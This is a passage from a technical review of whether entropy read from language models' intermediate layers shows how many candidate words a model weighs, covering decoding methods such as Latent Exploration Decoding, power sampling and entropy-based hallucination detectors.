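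A second, better analysis in *Lapras* examines the answers themselves. In one example per task, the probability of the top answer stayed well below the combined probability of the top two until late in the latent steps. In the written explanations, the model committed to an answer almost immediately. Again, this pattern does not distinguish a model that is weighing two answers from one that has no information yet. On a yes-or-no question, a model with no information would give each answer 50 percent, so its top answer would also be well below the combined 100 percent.

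The paper also varies the number of latent steps in one of its models from one to eight, but does not test it with zero. Cutting the steps from six to one reduced accuracy by 12.5 points on questions about how a changed signal would change the outcome, and by 4.7 points on engine faults. On the other three tasks, accuracy changed by about one point or less. The example with 22 effective tokens comes from the changed-signal questions, where the latent steps matter most. If the same readout were just as flat for heart signals, where removing five of the six steps makes almost no difference, the figure of 22 would be weak evidence of how many possibilities the model was using.

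## Sampling words from intermediate layers

If later layers select from candidate words in earlier ones, intermediate layers may contain sensible next words that the final layer has discarded. Sampling words from those intermediate layers should then sometimes produce correct answers that ordinary sampling misses.

The usual measure for such tests is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@16 also depends on how much the sixteen attempts differ.

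### Temperature after reinforcement learning

The simplest way to make a model's attempts more varied is to raise the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Higher temperatures improved accuracy for older reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They either made no difference to accuracy or lowered it for two recent models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and MiMo-7B-RL, which were trained with more reinforcement learning.

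Their explanation concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score depends only on whether the final answer is right, so training pushes hardest on the few tokens that decide between approaches, such as whether a proof begins by induction or by contradiction. Entropy should therefore fall most at those tokens. Tan and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than a proof, but the final distributions are narrow. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the top token typically has more than 90 percent of the probability, and the top two have more than 99 percent.

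### Latent Exploration Decoding

Their remedy, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), brings in the layers just before the last. At each token it works as follows:

1. Take the eight most probable tokens in the final distribution and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
2. Apply the output matrix to the seven preceding layers and record how much probability each gives to those eight tokens.
3. Starting with the final layer, add the layers' probabilities one layer at a time, and rescale each running total to sum to 1. This gives eight mixes.
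4. Choose the mix with the highest entropy.
5. Sample from that mix with a probability of 1 minus the final layer's top probability. Otherwise, sample from the final layer as usual.

LED does this only while the model is working through a problem, and uses ordinary sampling for the answer that follows.

An example with three tokens and three layers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the final layer gives "so", "wait" and "but" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08. The layer before it gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, and the layer before that gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.01. The mixes are:

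| Layers in the mix | "so" | "wait" | "but" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Last two | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Last three | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

LED picks the mix of all three layers but uses it only 30 percent of the time, because the final layer's top probability is 0.70. The overall chance of "wait" rises from 20 to 24 percent. LED does not use the 79 percent of probability that the earliest of the three layers gave to other tokens.

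### Size of the gains

Tan and colleagues tested LED on six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. On average across five models, pass@1 rose by 0.61 percentage points and pass@16 by 1.03.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, LED | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.20 | 79.32 | 89.19 | 89.86 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.21 | 70.84 | 86.23 | 86.72 |
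| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.65 | 83.92 | 90.87 | 92.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.10 | 51.65 | 77.35 | 79.99 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.65 | 78.14 | 90.14 | 89.87 |

The pass@16 gain matters most for the question of alternatives, but it depends on very few problems. One of the six sets, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The DeepSeek model solved 15 of them with ordinary sampling and 21 with LED, and the six extra problems account for about 0.67 points of the 1.03-point gain. On MiMo-7B-RL, one extra problem in the same set contributes more than the model's whole gain. All the experiments used one random seed. The pass@1 gains are smaller, but they are averaged over sixteen runs and appear in every model, so LED probably has some effect.

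QwQ-32B is the only model whose pass@16 fell. It is also the only one whose entropy rises at the last layer, after a sharp early drop and some fluctuation. Tan and colleagues suggest that its final distribution never collapsed, which would mean there was nothing for LED to restore. But higher temperatures still helped the DeepSeek model too, which had the largest pass@16 gain.

A gain from using earlier layers also does not show that those layers favour good words. DoLa, an older decoding method that Tan and colleagues also tested, uses them in the opposite way. It contrasts the final distribution with an earlier one to promote tokens whose probability has grown between the two. It still raised pass@16 by 0.15 to 0.45 points on the first three models in the table.

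### What the filter implies

When Tan and colleagues removed the eight-token filter, most answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers stopped the experiment. Most of what the intermediate layers favour is evidently unusable as a next word. The test is harsh, however, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking writes about 12,000 tokens per problem. Even if LED explores at only one token in twenty, it has about 600 chances to insert a word that derails the text. The failure shows that researchers cannot treat the readout of these layers as a list of words the model might sensibly say, but it doesn't prove that every word outside the filter is bad.

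With the filter in place, LED can only produce words from the final layer's top eight, so the intermediate layers only change the probabilities of those words. If LED does find solutions that ordinary sampling misses, reinforcement learning had made the necessary words improbable without removing them from the top eight.

LED also makes little use of the layers where entropy is highest. In Qwen3-4B, it reads only the last eight of 36 layers (29 to 36). Tan and colleagues chose this range partly to avoid the very high entropy in earlier layers. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy improved as they included more layers, up to twelve, and then levelled off. Layers at about that depth give almost no probability to the final layer's top tokens. The layers that supply most of what they call the "latent entropy reservoir" therefore don't improve LED's accuracy.

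Two further variants changed how much weight the earlier layers receive:

| Variant, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 78.20 | 89.19 |
| LED | 79.32 | 89.86 |
| LED with final normalisation at every layer | 77.97 | 90.65 |
| LED with each layer's eight probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 | 77.92 | 88.45 |

With normalisation, the earlier layers have more weight in the mix because they give the final layer's top tokens a larger share of probability. Pass@1 fell and pass@16 rose, as one would expect from a higher temperature on a model where temperature still works. Rescaling gives every layer equal weight, and both measures fell below those of ordinary sampling. The earlier layers' preferences among the eight tokens seem to help only when they have little weight.

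### A control for flattening

LED both flattens the final distribution and shifts probability towards tokens that have high probability in earlier layers. Only the shift depends on what the intermediate layers contain, and none of Tan and colleagues' comparisons separates the two effects.

Their temperature experiments come closest, but a higher temperature flattens the distribution at every token, whereas LED intervenes mainly where the model is uncertain. When LED explored at every token, pass@1 dropped to 64.63, so its advantage over a high temperature could come from when it explores. The top-eight filter does not explain the advantage, because ordinary sampling with that filter scored 78.24 and 89.12, almost the same as without it.

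A proper control would keep LED's filter and timing. At each step where LED explores, it would raise the temperature of the final distribution over the eight tokens until the entropy equalled that of LED's mix. In the example above, a temperature of about 1.16 gives the required 0.84 nats, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10. LED's mix has the same entropy but gives "wait" 0.32 and "but" only 0.06. If the control solved as many problems as LED, the intermediate layers would be contributing only a flatter distribution. If LED solved more, they would be contributing information about which of the less likely words is worth trying, which would be evidence for the breadth reading.

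The control may plausibly do well. Suppose a layer contained no relevant information and gave each of the eight tokens the same small probability. Adding it would make the mix more uniform and raise its entropy, so a rule that selects the mix with the highest entropy would include that layer. LED would then be a complicated way of raising the temperature at uncertain tokens.

The same experiments also tested a variant of Soft Thinking, the decoding method that feeds blends of words back into the model. This variant adds random noise to the final distribution and uses no intermediate layers. Averaged over the five models, it raised pass@16 by 0.54 points, about half as much as LED, but lowered pass@1 by 0.24 points. The blending makes it an imperfect control, but the result shows that noise in the final layer can produce gains of similar size.

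The best evidence that LED does more than flatten the final layer's probabilities comes from a single AIME problem. With the temperature at zero, ordinary decoding chose "actually", which had a high probability in the final layer. LED's mix gave "wait" a slightly higher probability than "actually". The model then re-examined the problem and solved it, while the ordinary run kept listing cases until it ran out of space. Raising the temperature can't reverse the order of two words, so the earlier layers did change the choice. But "wait" is common in reasoning text, and those layers might give it a high probability at many positions regardless of the problem. One could check this by replacing each layer's probabilities with their averages over many positions. If LED still worked, the layers would be adding a general tendency to reconsider rather than alternatives specific to this step.

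Tan and colleagues also used LED to generate the practice answers during GRPO training. The resulting model, tested with ordinary sampling, scored 43.10 percent on about 750 problems, compared with 41.99 percent for a model trained in the usual way. The difference is about eight problems, and interpreting it would require the same control.

### Recovering alternatives from the output alone

Other work recovers variety without reading any intermediate layer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) starts from the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, and samples whole answers x with probability proportional to

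p(x)^α

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives the entire answer and α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose a model begins with A 60 percent of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, while B, at 40 percent, has a single continuation. With α = 2, lowering the temperature at the first token makes A more likely, at 69 percent. Power sampling, as the method is called, gives B 82 percent, because B leads to the most probable complete answer.

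On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling did better than GRPO at nearly every k above 1, and at large k it matched or exceeded the base model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which describes a faster version, also found that GRPO's large advantage at one attempt shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The base model's final distribution therefore contains many of the solutions that reinforcement learning makes rare. LED is applied to models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it is not directly comparable to power sampling, but neither method needs a word that is missing from the final distribution.

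### Favouring answers whose entropy falls late

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* adds intermediate entropy to power sampling. For each token in an answer, the method finds the collapse depth, the earliest of seven probed layers where the logit lens entropy is at most 0.25 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.3. If no probed layer qualifies, the depth is that of the last layer. Dividing by the number of layers and averaging over tokens gives D(x), and the method then samples answers with probability proportional to

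p(x)^α e^(βD(x))

with α usually 4 and β equal to 5. It prefers answers whose entropy stays high until late in the network.

The preference is slight. An answer whose D is 0.05 higher gets the same advantage as it would from being 6 percent more probable. Yet accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by a median of about 4 points over power sampling. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose from 74.8 to 76.7 percent on MATH500 and from 57.4 to 61.9 percent on a harder set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on that model was only 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than with the best earlier sampler, and the sampling error on 500 questions is about 1.9 points.

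The paper's explanation for these gains, that a weak signal compounds over 160 sampling steps, is doubtful. If the sampler runs for long enough, it draws answers from the distribution above, in which D changes the odds between two answers by a factor of e^(5ΔD), where ΔD is the difference in D between them. Taking more steps doesn't change that factor. With only ten steps for each block of text, the sampler may be far from that distribution, but then its behaviour depends on details that the formula doesn't describe.

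The method tests whether late collapse goes with correct answers. It never takes a word from an intermediate layer, so it doesn't test directly whether those layers hold alternatives. In samples from the base model, late collapse is weakly associated with correct answers, with an AUC of about 0.6. On MATH500, accuracy was 0.17 among the answers with the lowest D and 0.41 among those with the highest. However, these figures pool 8,000 answers to 500 problems, so some of the association may reflect differences between problems, which wouldn't help a sampler choose between answers to the same problem.

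If high entropy means that the model is considering more words, a late drop in entropy means that it considers several candidates for longer. But D would also be low for answers that fall into repetition, which are usually wrong, because repeated text is easy to predict and its entropy could drop at an early layer. Comparing D only on tokens that are equally predictable in the final output would help to distinguish these explanations.

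The useful information is again near the output. Probing only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 of the 28-layer model gave 76.6 percent on MATH500, almost the same as probing all seven layers. Probing layers 1 to 4 gave 72.8 percent, which is worse than ignoring depth.

### Training an intermediate layer as a policy

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, treating each layer's decoded distribution as an "internal policy", a word-choosing strategy that reinforcement learning can train. They interpret high entropy in early layers as exploration of possible solutions. Entropy declined gradually with depth in Qwen models but fell abruptly in the last three layers of Llama models.

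They also measured how entropy changes across each feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B the change was positive in layers 1 to 6, near zero in layers 7 to 26 and negative after that. They call these three stages exploration, integration and convergence. The measure is hard to interpret because it compares two vectors on different scales. The entropy before the block is computed from the block's normalised input, and the entropy after it is computed from what the block adds, without normalisation. A block that adds a short vector will therefore look like exploration, whatever the vector encodes, and one that adds a long vector will look like convergence.

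Their training method first applies the reward to the distribution at one chosen layer for 20 or 30 steps, then continues with ordinary GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, this method reached an average accuracy of 58.5 percent on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 55.1 percent for GRPO alone. With 70 steps on the chosen layer instead of 30, average accuracy fell to 9.9 percent.

The gain doesn't show that the layer already held alternatives, because the practice answers come from the model's final output and no word is ever sampled from the intermediate layer. Training also changed layer 6, making its vectors more like those of the final layer. The choice of layer hardly mattered on Qwen3-4B, where training layer 6, in the supposed exploration phase, gave 58.5 percent and training layer 35, just before the output, gave 58.3 percent. The difference was larger on Qwen3-8B, at 66.4 and 60.7 percent,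 so the entropy pattern may still help decide which layer to train.

### Post-training and intermediate entropy

The argument for LED assumes that post-training narrows the final distribution and leaves the intermediate layers largely as they were. There is good evidence for the narrowing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B more than 22,000 factual questions and measured the output entropy at the first token of the answer:

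| Stage of training | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 37.5 |
| After imitating example answers | 2.82 | 16.7 |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only about an eighth of the total fall, so other kinds of post-training can clearly narrow the output too. The questions have short factual answers, and the proportions may differ in long mathematical solutions.

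For the intermediate layers, the results conflict:

| Study | Models compared | Where in the text | Intermediate entropy after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* | Mathematical models before and after reinforcement learning | All tokens of worked solutions | Stays high to greater depth |
| Huang and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B | First token of confident short answers | Lower at layer 16 |
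| Tan, Wang and colleagues | Several models before and after further training | All tokens of worked solutions | Hardly changes |

If entropy measured how many words a model considers, the reported results would imply that post-training makes models consider more words, fewer words and about the same number. The reported effects are also large. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* reports that entropy in the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B falls below 2.5 nats by layer 10, whereas in the version trained with reinforcement learning it stays above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. Those values correspond to effective numbers of about 12 and 148 words. Huang and colleagues report a difference in the opposite direction, of 2.72 standard deviations at layer 16.

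That figure is weaker evidence about the number of candidates than it appears. Huang and colleagues also report that entropy stayed above 2 nats up to layer 26 in every group, including the instruction-tuned models. The two results can both be true, because a difference of a few tenths of a nat is many standard deviations if the answers within each group vary little. Their results partly agree with the claim of a later collapse. In Qwen3-8B, the final top token settled at layer 35 of 36 on average after instruction tuning, compared with layer 32 in the base model, but in Mistral-7B it settled at around layer 28 in both.

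Differences in normalisation may explain part of the conflict. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* applies the final normalisation at every layer. Tan, Wang and colleagues leave it out because it made their entropy curves less stable. Huang and colleagues include it in the formula in their main text but not in the one in their appendix. Without normalisation, post-training could change the entropy just by making the vectors longer or shorter.

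The studies also compared different models. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* and Tan, Wang and colleagues both examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but one found a large change and the other found almost none. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* compared it with a version trained by reinforcement learning, while Tan, Wang and colleagues compared it with a version trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. They also treated normalisation differently, so either difference could explain why their results disagree.

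Token position probably matters most for the results of Huang and colleagues, because the first token of an answer comes straight after the prompt. In their main evaluation, base models received two solved examples in a question-and-answer layout, while instruction-tuned models received the question in their own chat format. Removing the chat format from Mistral-7B reduced its confident errors from 1,630 to 864, so the format strongly affects the output. If the layer measurements used these prompts, some of the difference at layer 16 comes from the prompts rather than the models' training.

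The selection of problems could also have produced part of the opposite result. All twelve comparisons in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling* use only problems that the post-trained model solved and the base model got wrong. Within a single base model, wrong answers already tend to collapse earlier than right ones. A gap between the two models would therefore appear on these problems even if reinforcement learning did not change the depth of collapse.

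Researchers could resolve most of this by running a base model and its post-trained version on the same solutions, some right and some wrong. They would plot each model's entropy across layers, with and without the final normalisation, both at the first token of the answer and within the reasoning. A tuned lens trained on the base model could be used for both, since such lenses have transferred well to fine-tuned models. If the two profiles matched, the published differences would come from the texts and the readouts. If they still differed, researchers could then test whether the layers with higher entropy give more probability to words that lead to correct solutions.

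## Predicting errors from intermediate entropy

Intermediate entropy can help predict whether a model's answer is wrong even if it doesn't measure how many words the model is considering. The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a readout that made every effective number of candidates a hundred times too large would have the same AUC as an accurate one. A trained classifier doesn't even need the order to be consistent across layers, because it can learn that errors go with high entropy at one layer and low entropy at another, whatever the reason.

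### Three entropies per layer

*TriLens* uses entropy to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or contradict the supplied text. It computes three logit lens entropies at each layer, one each for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 numbers per answer. A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong. The researchers tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, using 10,000 examples from each dataset, half of them wrong.

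The detector beat ICR Probe, an earlier method based on how each layer updates the residual stream, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 11 of them it also beat the five other methods tested. These are the AUCs, averaged over the three models:

| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, adjusted for answer length | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
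| ICR Probe | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Residual stream entropy, best single layer | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Residual stream entropy, all layers | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| All three entropies, all layers | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Adding the entropies of the two blocks' outputs raised the overall average from 0.87 to 0.91. But *TriLens* cautions that a single block's output is not a next-token prediction, so some of the detector's success comes from entropies that are not interpreted as counts of candidate words.

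The models in this test were also given finished answers instead of generating their own. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. The entropies therefore come from a model processing mistakes it didn't make, and they could differ just because right and wrong answers are worded differently. This is more plausible because the best single layers for Gemma 2 on HaluEval and SQuAD2 were the second and third of 42, where a vector contains little beyond the current token and its neighbours. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best layer was the last or second-to-last in every model, which looks more like ordinary uncertainty about the output.

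Differences in wording can be enough to produce high scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared the texts of right and wrong answers without using a model's internal vectors, and reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their detector trained on upper-layer vectors scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. They did not test *TriLens*, and their prompts contained both the right and the wrong answer, which makes it easier to tell them apart by wording. The same detector reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a dataset of freely written answers, so internal vectors may well contain real signs of error, but the text comparison also scored 0.77 on that dataset.

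Answer length is another shortcut. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer, including those in HaluEval. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of several sampled answers predicted errors with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for length-adjusted output entropy. With Mistral-7B, length had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.66 for entropy. Length-adjusted entropy still correlated with length, at 0.31 in Llama and −0.75 in Mistral. A classifier trained separately on each model could use the correlation whether it was positive or negative.

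*TriLens* reports some evidence against such shortcuts. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 on their own dataset. Many detectors transfer less well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that classifiers based on internal vectors often relied on cues specific to one dataset. The transfer in *TriLens* makes it unlikely that the entropies reflect only a quirk of one dataset, but it doesn't rule out a cue that all four datasets share, such as wrong answers being longer.

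### The choice of lens

In *LLM Microscope*, six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters generated their own answers to questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicted which answers were correct. For every layer, the classifier used the entropy of the readout, the rank and negative log probability of the token the model then produced, and whether that token was in the top-p set. With the logit lens, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.71 and 0.94 on MMLU.

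The TriviaQA scores are not directly comparable with those in *TriLens* because the two studies built their examples differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that this is a general problem in hallucination detection, since how a benchmark is built changes what a detector has to predict.

For three of the models, the researchers could also use trained tuned lenses:

| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
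|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The tuned lens was slightly worse in all six comparisons. When the researchers trained a separate classifier on each layer, neither lens was consistently better.

The choice of lens hardly matters for predicting errors, although it matters a great deal for counting candidates. Suppose the logit lens gives a layer an effective number of 1,000 on average and the tuned lens gives it 20. These counts can't both be right, but if they rise on the same questions, they predict errors equally well. We therefore can't tell which count to believe from how well it predicts errors. The classifiers also used ranks and probabilities, so the comparison is not about entropy alone.

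The study doesn't establish how much the earlier layers add to the prediction. In every model, the most important features were the entropy and negative log probability at the final layer, and the last five or so layers mattered more than the rest. Yet classifiers that used only the layers before the last did better than those that used only the last. This may be because they had many times more features, including some from the second-to-last layer. Several noisy estimates of the same confidence can predict errors better than one, even if none of them contains new information.

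*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) also finds that intermediate confidence predicts correctness, and similarly describes a model as an ensemble of weaker and stronger predictors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) finds that the last few layers are nearly sufficient for estimating confidence on mathematical word problems, with only a marginal gain from including earlier ones.

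### Wrong answers and late commitment

If middle layers choose between candidates, a model might settle on an answer at a later layer when it is unsure. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They applied softmax to only the answer labels' logits and recorded the layer at which the top label settled. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones.

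The probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although it ended lower for wrong answers. Wrong answers also settled slightly later. The paper states that 97 percent of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive and that 80 percent were below 0.3. The 85 values in its table give 95 and 68 percent, but by either count most of the correlations are positive and weak. At a correlation of 0.3, the settling layer accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in correctness.

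This weak link could arise without longer deliberation. When the answer is wrong, the model's preferred label tends to have a smaller lead, which later layers can reverse more easily. The top label would then change later on average, even if the model weighed no more options than usual.

The results don't refute the breadth reading either. A model can be confidently wrong, or right by a lucky guess, so wrong answers are only a rough indicator of uncertainty. The settling layer is also only where the most probable label stops changing, and other labels can still be almost as probable after it. For example, B could lead from layer 15 onwards with a probability of 0.28 while A, C and D have 0.24 each.

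Kim and colleagues also found that the difference in settling layer between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model did better. The trend was statistically significant in two of the five models. They take it as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty. Guessing could also produce this pattern. When a model mostly guesses on a dataset, its right answers are about as uncertain as its wrong ones, so their settling layers should differ little.

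### From prediction to meaning

A measure can predict errors without containing any information about how the model handles an individual question. Predictive success therefore doesn't by itself show that entropy measures the model's uncertainty. *TriLens*, for example, describes its entropies as tracking how certainty forms across the layers, but they could predict errors even if that description were wrong.

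Suppose that the entropy at some layer depends only on the subject, and is always 5 nats for chemistry and 4 for geography. A model answers 100 questions on each and gets 40 wrong in chemistry and 10 in geography. Chemistry then accounts for four fifths of the wrong answers and two fifths of the right ones. Using entropy to predict errors across all 200 questions gives an AUC of 0.70, even though entropy cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either subject. That AUC is within the range that Ali and colleagues reported for entropy profiles on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

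The format of the questions matters too. *LLM Microscope* also measured how much each feed-forward block changes the logit lens distribution. This change predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.77, but was close to chance on MMLU. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, the trend in entropy from token to token separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUC of 0.94 in Llama and Qwen models. The AUC fell to about 0.35, worse than chance, when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style.

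A classifier can even benefit from the readout's errors. If the logit lens works badly on rare names, and the model also makes more mistakes about them, then the lens's errors will predict the model's mistakes. Correcting the lens would make the count of candidate words more accurate but could make the classifier worse.

A model can also consider several candidates with little risk of error. For example, "Name a prime number below 10" has four right answers, and a model may weigh all of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models' correct answers had higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers, which made them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. On ambiguous questions, by contrast, models often picked one interpretation and answered confidently.

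*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that information about a question's ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty, because uncertainty reflects both ambiguity and lack of knowledge. If entropy in an intermediate layer predicted errors well on a mix of ambiguous and unambiguous questions without that information, it would have to reflect more than the number of valid answers.

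Other evidence suggests that models represent uncertainty and error partly separately. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's vector into many simpler features. Some features were associated with uncertainty, some with wrong answers and some with both. Three of the features associated with both, all from one layer, predicted correctness almost as well as entropy did, with an AUC within 0.02. A few general signs of unreliability may therefore be enough to predict errors well, and these signs need not encode any alternative words.

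### Better tests

*TriLens* compares a trained classifier with an untrained output-entropy score, so its advantage over that score reflects both the training and the information from earlier layers. Researchers could separate the two by first training a classifier on the final layer's entropy, the length of the answer and the subject of the question, and then adding the intermediate entropies. If this improved the predictions, the intermediate entropies would at least contain something that output entropy and these simple cues do not.

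Testing whether a classifier transfers between models and readouts would be more demanding. *TriLens* trains a new classifier for each model, so each classifier can adapt to its model's biases. If the entropies were good counts of candidate words, a classifier trained on one model should work on another at similar relative depths. One trained on logit lens entropies should also work on tuned lens entropies from the same text. If the classifier had to be retrained each time, it would probably have learned the peculiarities of one model or readout.

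Even a classifier that transferred between models could be detecting difficulty, since hard questions are often hard for every model. To separate difficulty from the number of candidate words, researchers need prompts that are equally difficult but have different numbers of valid answers. For example, "Name a month with exactly 30 days" has four right answers, and "Name the month with fewer than 30 days" has one. Both prompts are easy and similar in length and subject.

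If a middle layer represents the valid answers, its readout should divide most of the probability among April, June, September and November for the 30-day question and give most of it to February for the other, so entropy should be higher for the 30-day question. If the layer represents only that a month comes next, the readout should spread over all twelve months for both questions, and the entropy should be about the same. With many such pairs, some easy and some hard, researchers could test whether intermediate entropy varies with the number of valid answers or with the model's error rate.
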